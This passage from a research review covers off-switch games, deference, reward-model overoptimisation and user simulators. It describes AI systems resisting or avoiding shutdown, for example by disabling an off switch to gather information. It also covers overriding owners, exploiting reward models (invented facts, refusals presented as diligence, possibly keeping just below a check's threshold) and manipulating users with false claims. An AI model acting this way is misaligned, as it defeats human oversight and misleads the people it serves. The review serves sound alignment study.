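value of waiting = 3.2 (1 − q) − 1.2 q = 3.2 − 4.4q

Waiting beats acting only if q is below about 0.27. Suppose q is actually 0.1, but the assistant's human model puts it at 0.3. The assistant calculates that waiting is worth 1.88 and acting is worth 2.0, so it changes the flight without asking. Waiting would have been worth 2.76, so the owner loses 0.76 on average, even though the assistant shares her goal and has the right odds for the flight.

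Being unsure about q doesn't solve this. An assistant that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 uses the average, 0.3, and still overrides her. The mistake can also persist, because an assistant that never waits doesn't find out what she would have decided.

A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1, the owner would block the good flight 2% of the time and allow the bad one 0.2% of the time, so waiting would be worth 3.14. Acting is better than waiting only if β is below about 0.22. Overestimating β was the more dangerous error for the kitchen that acted after a few lunches, but here underestimating β leads the system to bypass the owner. A designer therefore can't make a system safe in both respects by deliberately setting β too high or too low.

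Sometimes the machine should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the flight assistant became 95% sure that the change was good, it would wait only for someone with q below about 7%. It would then override an owner with q = 10%, even if it had estimated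 her reliability correctly.

Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and can learn from them. The paper proves that if the person isn't perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers her preferences can do better than one that obeys every order, but only by sometimes disobeying. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

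They then gave the robot wrong models. One kind of robot has no prior belief about what people want and chooses the reward function that makes the orders most probable. A wrong β doesn't change its actions, because β only rescales the rewards it infers. The theoretically optimal robot has a prior, and β determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to that prior, so a wrong β can change its actions.

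Errors about which features of an action the person might care about were more serious. In simulations, robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Robots that lacked a relevant feature disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

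They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it infers a reward function from that order alone and checks whether that function would lead it to take the ordered action. Almost any order should pass, because some reward function usually makes the ordered action the best choice. If too many fail, the robot keeps obeying.

Suppose the household robot that scores paths only by length and speed has three equally fast paths to choose from. Its owner orders the one of middle length because the dog is asleep on the shortest and a child is playing on the longest. If she simply preferred shorter or longer paths, she would have ordered the shortest or the longest, so the robot can tell that its model is missing something. In the simulations, robots with this test did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't.

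Like the earlier check on how well a model fits, this test would miss the cake habit, which looks just like a preference for cake.

### When the reward function contains an error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these guarantees require the machine's beliefs to be sound, whereas people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed. In his examples, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, who knows which value is correct. In one system in ten, a programming error in the sign turns the −50 into +54.

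The faulty system is uncertain about her preferences, but it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no order from her can change its choice. The risky action loses her 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than her largest possible gain. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the system decides whether to comply, because it assigns an expected value of 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to continuing.

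Carey says a wrong prior could easily cause the same failure, and wrong discount rates could cause related ones. He doesn't work through a wrong model of human rationality, but the flight assistant with the wrong q shows that such a model can also make a machine override someone it should have obeyed.

He also gives a case that defeats the test Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person always orders the good action, so the system predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. Then it starts acting on its own and always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the system could ignore shutdown orders permanently. The test can detect missing preferences only if the system correctly records what the person ordered.

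### After the machine has learned what it can

Another objection applies even without such a bug. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a capable machine would do better to learn what the person knows and then act without her. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports a short exchange on it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

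In the post's example, an AI thinks people want the world filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability, but they actually want none of these. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue. If it guessed between the other two, it would expect a 50% chance of being right. Shutting down seems better than guessing if people left to themselves would achieve more than half of what the AI considers possible. But the AI would do better still, given its beliefs, to prevent the shutdown, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and produce whichever they prefer.

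The flight assistant could similarly disable its off switch, look at its owner's calendar and then decide. If the calendar is accurate, this is worth 3.2, the same as waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes and more than waiting for one who makes them 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then choose.

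Russell replies that the AI in the post is certain of something false, which would happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He thinks an AI should start with a weak prior that rules out very little, and narrow it gradually. While it can still learn, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He also treats "keep observing" as an action the AI would have to propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. Otherwise, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

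Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, which can happen long before it is certain. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now so that it can act later. He thinks any learning rule we currently know how to write would leave the AI's average estimate far from what people value. He accepts that learning values may be easier than writing them by hand, and that a perfect learning rule could produce an AI that needs no correction. But if the rule contained an error, the AI would not let anyone fix it.

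According to the post, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that they cannot correct. A weak prior over reward functions does not rule this out, because the AI also needs a human model to interpret the evidence. The system that watched the diner with the cake habit would have become almost certain that she preferred cake even if it had initially given every possible preference some probability. If she then told it to stop serving cake, a system that gave this order the same weight as any other choice would hardly change its estimate.

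Russell's proposal therefore requires the system to be uncertain about the human model as well as the reward function. The system could then consider that the diner's lunches may reflect a habit, and treat a deliberate instruction to stop as better evidence of what she wants. But it can't learn from lunch records that her instructions are more trustworthy than her habits, so a designer has to assume it.

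Russell also says that an AI whose reward function differs from the true one by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. This is true if the 0.1% measures lost value, but it doesn't necessarily hold if the 0.1% measures an error in the human model. Skalse and Abate showed that a tiny error in an assumed discount factor can badly distort the ranking of policies.

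### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational person who shares the robot's goal. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

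| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, but can't say which type it has, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected value of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the expected value to 1.75. This is the best they can do, so even an assistant that shares her goal perfectly should sometimes act without asking her.

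If the assistant could tell her which type of code it has, it could always ask, and the expected value would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows, or whom it can tell everything it has observed. But giving the person more information can make the machine defer less often if she still doesn't know everything it knows. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, under the best plan it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it defer less often, if the messages still can't convey everything it has observed.

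These results assume that the person interprets the machine's request correctly. In the first example, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what a request implies. Giving her more information can then lead to worse results, so a machine that could choose what she saw might have an incentive to withhold information. The examples cover a single decision and assume that there is no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

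*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine in an assistance game shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. One is that the machine knows what the person has observed. Another is that the person never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better. Someone who makes mistakes 10% of the time doesn't meet that condition.

### Making deference independent of the inferred reward

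Designers could instead have the machine obey shutdown orders regardless of what it has inferred about people's preferences. Carey tested several ways of doing this in his example with the sign error. The last column of the table assumes the person gives the best possible orders.

| Design | What the faulty system does | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| It decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | Below 0 |
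| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid situations where the switch works | Avoids them | Below 0 |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a system without the fault | 0 |
| It instead gets a reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Above 0 |
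| It gets the same compensation, but avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | Avoids the switch | Below 0 |

The compensation in the last two rows is a version of utility indifference, which aims to make a machine indifferent to whether people switch it off. This method does not require an accurate model of what people want, but the table shows that a trivial side benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, can defeat it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, in which the machine plans as though no shutdown will ever happen. This gives it no reason to resist a shutdown, but also no reason to keep the switch working.

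Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can check rigorously. The system containing it should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could be described within the assistance game framework, but he doesn't provide a design.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also treats shutdown as a requirement in its own right, but only in specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may depend on the situation. Designers of the autonomous car, for example, could require it to obey an adult passenger but not a toddler. They would need their own human model to decide whose orders count. Obeying a person who is wrong half the time would reduce the expected value of the flight decision from 2.0 to 1.0. But the designers could revise their rule after seeing the results, whereas a machine that had wrongly judged people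 to be unreliable might not let them correct it.

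## Why does stronger optimisation make errors in a human model worse?

An error in a human model does more damage the harder a system searches for options that the model rates highly. If a chatbot writes two replies and sends the one its reward model scores higher, a scoring error will sometimes favour the worse reply and sometimes the better one. If it writes 10,000 replies and sends the one with the highest score, a reply scored far too high is much more likely to be sent than one scored accurately, so the search selects for overestimates as well as for quality.

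Suppose that a reply's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and standard normal, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 replies then scores about 3.5 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both averages are zero, it is

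expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1 here, so half of the 3.5 is true value and half is error. The best of 10,000 replies scores about 5.4, and half of that is error too. The wider search raises the overestimate from about 1.8 to 2.7, but it raises the true value by the same amount. The top-scoring reply is still the best choice, even though its score overstates its true value.

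### When very large errors are not so rare

That result depends on how the errors are distributed. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 practically never happens. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A very high score then almost always comes from an enormous error on a reply of ordinary true value, because an excellent reply with a fairly large error is much less likely.

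The table replaces the normal errors with a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Replies searched | Average true value of the top scorer, normal errors | Average true value of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 replies scores about 30 on average, and over 99% of that is error. Searching through more replies helps at first but eventually undoes the benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value falls back to the average as the required score rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

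Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens as the search widens when true value has a maximum, as it does when an answer is simply right or wrong. With normal errors, the top scorer's true value approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average. These results assume that the errors are independent of true value. If the reward model's errors vary most on the worst replies, the highest scores eventually go to bad replies, and even normal errors can make the top scorer worse than a random pick.

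Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a targeted search for high-scoring strings of text found only modest gains. This suggests that the errors are also light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true value, because other researchers had already seen quality fall under strong optimisation, which independent, light-tailed errors would not cause.

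### Searching where nobody has collected data

Quality can fall when a strong search leaves the range of situations that engineers fitted the human model to. Suppose a canteen has served portions of between 200 and 400 grams, and its diners preferred the larger ones. A straight line fitted to their choices predicts those choices well but gives the highest score to the largest plate available, even one with four kilograms of food. The error is systematic, so more records of ordinary lunches would not remove it. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in chatbots. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher without limit.

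Stuart Armstrong takes this idea to its extreme in a 2014 essay, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. In his thought experiment, a person inspects possible future worlds, and the one she likes best becomes real. She can check only a small part of each world, so some worlds could pass all her checks while hiding terrible suffering. Armstrong calls these siren worlds. He first imagines an evil AI designing one, then argues that no such AI is needed, because a search through every possible world would find siren worlds anyway.

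Siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the suffering and the means to conceal it. Armstrong therefore adds marketing worlds, which are the worlds that best impress the inspector and need not conceal anything evil. The inspector would rate a world of puppets that constantly display happiness above a world of happy people, because happy people don't constantly display their happiness. An extra check would not solve the problem, because the search would then favour worlds that also pass that check.

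No real system can search all possible worlds, so we cannot learn from the essay how much optimisation is too much. Researchers have tried to measure that with language models.

### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues needed the true value of a very large number of replies, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

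As they optimised harder, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Choosing the best of n replies: R = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constant a reflects the initial benefit of optimising, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxies had a smaller b. When a system chooses the best of n replies, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 1.9 for n = 100. If the gold score peaks there, the formula implies that the whole gain is lost when d doubles, which takes about five million replies. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results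 for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data.

These experiments used language models of the GPT-3 generation. The gold model's scores were also consistent and correct by definition, so the curves leave out errors in human judgement. However, the pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

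Newer work explains how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

average gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and at most 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, because increasing K much beyond log(pM) cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy.

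Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M as the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. They selected among existing replies rather than training a new policy, and they again used the gold model in place of people.

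Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with reinforcement learning in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in the proxy's score had no matching rise in gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off and hardly fell, which they attribute to a penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. Their policies and proxies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

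Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the replies were correct at least as often as average. All six exceptions were on short programming tasks. For three reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often than a program chosen at random. A moderate search therefore didn't make the chosen replies less accurate for most reward models in this test, but a test with 32 replies can't show what would happen with 10,000.

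A reward model's average accuracy can hide such failures, because a wide search uses only the top of the model's ranking. When a system picks the highest-scoring of 64 replies, its choice comes from the top 1% of that ranking nearly half the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates what happens when a reward model ranks all replies correctly except the best few per cent, which it ranks in reverse. Results look acceptable under weak optimisation but collapse as optimisation gets stronger.

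### Exploiting the model and influencing the person

In all these experiments, the standard of true value stayed fixed whatever the language model wrote. A real person can change, so a system can also score well by influencing her rather than by exploiting errors in its model of her.

Comparing the model's prediction with the person's real response helps to distinguish exploiting the model from influencing the person. If a system exploits the model, the prediction that she will be satisfied is wrong, because she isn't, or wouldn't be if she could see what she was getting. The prediction can be exactly right when a system influences her, because the system has produced the predicted response.

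Wang and colleagues provide an example of exploitation with two proxies. One could not check facts but gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against this proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The other proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Policies trained against it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the language model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

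In Armstrong's example of influence, an inspector looks into a siren world that seems strange at first but hints at something deeper. The longer she looks, the more she seems to learn about what makes a life worthwhile, and the world resolves each of her doubts. By the end she approves of it wholeheartedly. A model that predicted her approval would be correct, even though she acquired the standards she judged by while looking at the world.

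A more accurate human model reduces exploitation. Wang and colleagues increased the training data for their proxies from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When they picked the best of 64 replies, the share of the proxy's gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold score fell from 42% to 17%.

A more accurate human model can also make it easier to influence people. Suppose a canteen programs its ordering screen to maximise the chance that a diner accepts its suggestion. She accepts salad 60% of the time and pie 40%, but she accepts pie 80% of the time if the screen first claims the pie has nearly sold out. A crude model that treats her tastes as fixed predicts 40% for pie with or without the claim, so the screen suggests salad. If the model correctly predicts the claim's effect, the screen makes the claim and suggests pie.

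Some cases fit both descriptions, such as the wrong answers that persuaded evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. Even if a reward model predicted those evaluators' approval without error, a system could still exploit the difference between what they approved and what they wanted. Where the objective itself rewards the user's response, a designer has to change the objective as well as the human model.

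### What limits on optimisation can guarantee

The most common limit on optimisation is a KL penalty. The system maximises its expected score minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to keep replies within the range where the reward model is reliable.

If the true values of the reference policy's replies are light-tailed, a small KL divergence from that policy keeps the average true value close to its original level. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, the argument of Aouad and colleagues shows that a divergence of K can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The same argument shows that the average can fall by no more than this, so a small K limits the harm and the benefit equally. Kwa and colleagues give a more hopeful guarantee that if errors are light-tailed and independent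 of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit.

A penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy is ineffective when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a billion of the reference policy's replies is scored 1,000 too high. A policy that gives such replies one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If one reply in a billion billion is scored a million too high, giving such replies one time in a million raises the average score by the same amount, at a divergence of about 0.00003. A policy can therefore earn a high average score while staying almost identical to the reference and no more useful. If errors were normally distributed, replies scored 1,000 too high would be so rare that the first change would require a divergence of about 500.

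Staying near the reference policy also gives little protection when the score is wrong about replies that policy often gives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two small examples that start with a true reward of 0.31. In one, the score is wrong about rare replies, and optimisation raises the true reward to 0.67 before stronger optimisation lowers it to 0.40. In the other, the largest error is in the score for a reply the reference policy often gives, and even a method that can change the policy only within fixed bounds lowers the true reward to 0.04.

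The penalty's measured benefit is modest. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation differently. A system that quantilises at 1% ranks the actions the reference policy might take and picks at random from the top 1%, so no action is more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilising system does so at most one time in 10,000, however wrong the human model is. Armstrong suggests something similar: his inspector could choose at random among all the worlds she finds acceptable. If one world in a thousand is acceptable and one in a billion is a siren world, she would pick a siren world at most one time in a million.

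This guarantee requires a reference policy that rarely does harm. It also weakens quickly over several steps, because a system that quantilises each of ten actions separately could make a harmful sequence 100^10 times as likely. The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues' proof about heavy-tailed errors applies to systems that pick at random from everything above a high score, and it shows that the expected true value of their picks returns to the average.

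An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. If four models with independent errors score the replies from the opening example, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the highest-scoring of 100 replies has a true value of about 2.2 instead of 1.8. Averaging doesn't help if all four models make the same mistakes.

Reward models often share mistakes because developers train them on similar data. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against an ensemble of two reward models, using the lower of their two scores as the reward. The reward models came from different model families but had learned from the same pool of comparisons, and neither could check facts. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained policy's replies to the untrained policy's 61% of the time, compared with 67% without the ensemble.

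The same two proxies were more useful for deciding what to check. In another condition, the gold model scored a reply whenever one proxy rated it much higher than the other did, and the policy lost reward if the reply's original score had been too high. The win rate rose to 73%, with about 8% of the replies checked. The policy may have learned to keep the disagreement between the proxies just below the threshold for a check, but the evidence was slight and not statistically clear.

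Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training a model against the policies that would exploit it. They study simulators of physical environments, in which an agent practises before it acts in the real world. Engineers usually fit a simulator to be accurate on average, but an agent can learn to seek out the few situations where it is wrong. Dann and colleagues instead choose the simulator M′ that solves

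minimise over M′ the maximum over policies π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M′)|

V(π, M) is what policy π would earn in the real environment M, and V(π, M′) is what it would earn in the simulator M′. Fitting the simulator is a minimax problem because it minimises the largest gap between these values that any policy could find. In practice, an adversary earns reward for reaching situations that the simulator predicts badly, and the engineers then collect real data in those situations and refit the simulator. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

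The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent every situation a relevant policy might visit. If some policy visits a situation 50 times as often as it appears in the data, the bound on the gap is at least 50 times as large as it would be based on average error alone. If the data omit the situation, there is no guarantee.

Dann and colleagues suggest that their approach could also address the exploitation of reward models. It could extend to simulated users too, since they are simulators in much the same sense. With a human model, collecting real data would mean showing people the outputs that the adversary found and recording their responses. Retraining a reward model on fresh ratings during optimisation is a simple version of this. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the optimisation into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to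 the final gold score.

Minimax training addresses only exploitation. The adversary looks for gaps between the predicted response and the real one, and successful manipulation leaves no gap. If the ordering screen's model correctly predicts that a false claim about the pie will raise acceptance to 80%, the adversary finds no error, and the screen will still show the claim.

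## What do assistants learn from simulated users?

A reward model can grade a finished reply but can't answer an assistant's questions. An assistant that rebooks flights has to ask which booking the customer means, propose a change and respond if she objects, so training it requires someone to play the customer. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that developers often give this part to a language model because simulated conversations are cheap and easy to produce in bulk, and a half-trained assistant can't harm a simulated customer. Unrealistic simulated customers make test scores misleading, and in training they also change how the assistant behaves.

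In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far, the assistant's action is its next reply, and the user's answer determines the next state. Suh and colleagues therefore describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict an agent's surroundings in text. They count a user's reply among the things these models predict, alongside a webpage or a program's output.

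Training searches for the assistant policy π that maximises

J(π, U) = expected value of R(z, conversation between π and U)

The simulator knows what the simulated user wants from the conversation, but the assistant sees only her messages. The assistant practises with simulated users, but the developer wants it to earn a high expected reward with real people. If the simulated user always gives her booking number in her first message, the assistant never has a conversation in which the number is missing, so it gets no practice in asking for it.

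### Partners that don't play like people

Researchers encountered this problem before they used language models to simulate users. Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup. Agents that trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but poorly with people. The researchers then trained a network to imitate recorded human play and trained a new agent with it as a partner. The new agent did better with people.

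The failure is specific to cooperation. A chess program trained against itself does no worse when a human opponent plays worse than it expected, but a cook whose plan relies on the other cook fetching a plate at the right moment does worse if she fetches an onion instead.

*AssistanceZero* studies a harder cooperative task, an assistance game in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct block earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. Earlier work on assistance games mostly modelled the person as a planner or as an agent trained to do the task well, but these models can differ greatly from real players. A model can also be trained to imitate recorded play. The best human models in this study combined imitation with planning through a method called piKL, which searches ahead for good moves but stays close to those an imitation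 network predicts a person would make.

The standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed to produce a useful assistant even with a fixed human model. The table shows results on houses outside the assistants' training data, with an imitation-based model simulating the person.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks the human model placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
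|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Trained with PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, an assistant that isn't shown the plan usually places the wrong block and loses a point, so assistants trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. In the AssistanceZero algorithm, a neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a separate tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

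In a study with real players, the AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant pretrained and fine-tuned like a chatbot, and nearly as helpful as an expert human player. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant broke the rest of the extra blocks. This is good evidence that training with a human model can carry over to people, but players in this game can only move, place blocks and break them, and a user who can type anything is harder to model.

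### How simulated customers differ from real ones

τ-bench is a test for customer-service agents. An agent has to follow a company's rules while it changes flight bookings or shop orders, and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They compared these people with 31 language-model simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, was the same throughout.

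They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores cover the customer's behaviour: her style, how much information she gives at once, how she handles uncertainty, and how she reacts when something goes wrong. If a habit appears at rate M among simulated customers and H among people, its similarity is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7. The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures whether the simulator rates conversations as people do.

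When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people with one another, the groups scored 92.7. The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. About two thirds of this gap came from style and ratings, while DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to the human score on reactions to problems. The index therefore gives a lot of weight to differences that may not affect whether a task gets done. Some of these differences are large, as the GPT-4o figures show.

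| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to provide all their details at once. One might open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, whereas a real customer writes that she needs help with a return under "Sarah". Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

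Success rates were lower with four models built to simulate people or write like them than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. A simulator can therefore make a test harder without being more realistic, and a success rate close to the human one would not by itself show that the simulator is realistic.

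The simulators also tended to rate the agent more highly than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall score by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Participants' judgments also differed from τ-bench's own check, which compares the final database with the expected one. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. But participants can be wrong, since a customer can't see the database or check whether the agent broke the airline's rules.

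The participants were themselves playing a written role and had no real flight at stake, so real customers may be more impatient. Most were English-speaking Americans, and the word lists used to detect politeness or frustration are approximate.

Instructing the simulator to behave more realistically may not work well. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the agent's success rates matched those with human users less well.

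*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found a similar limit with simulated users of a conversational search engine. A prompted simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and no prompt, even one that asked for short messages, lowered it below 0.85. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages, and then on its own most human-looking messages, lowered it to 0.45.

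The difference affected the simulators' estimates of how well search worked. Where real users' queries retrieved little of relevance, the prompted simulator overestimated retrieval quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none. Asking for short messages reduced the overestimate to 0.087. The fine-tuned simulator's overestimate was 0.014, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate component that judges whether passages are relevant ranked search systems in broadly the same order as human assessors. Simulated judgements may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems, even when simulated queries make the chosen system appear to fail less often than it does.

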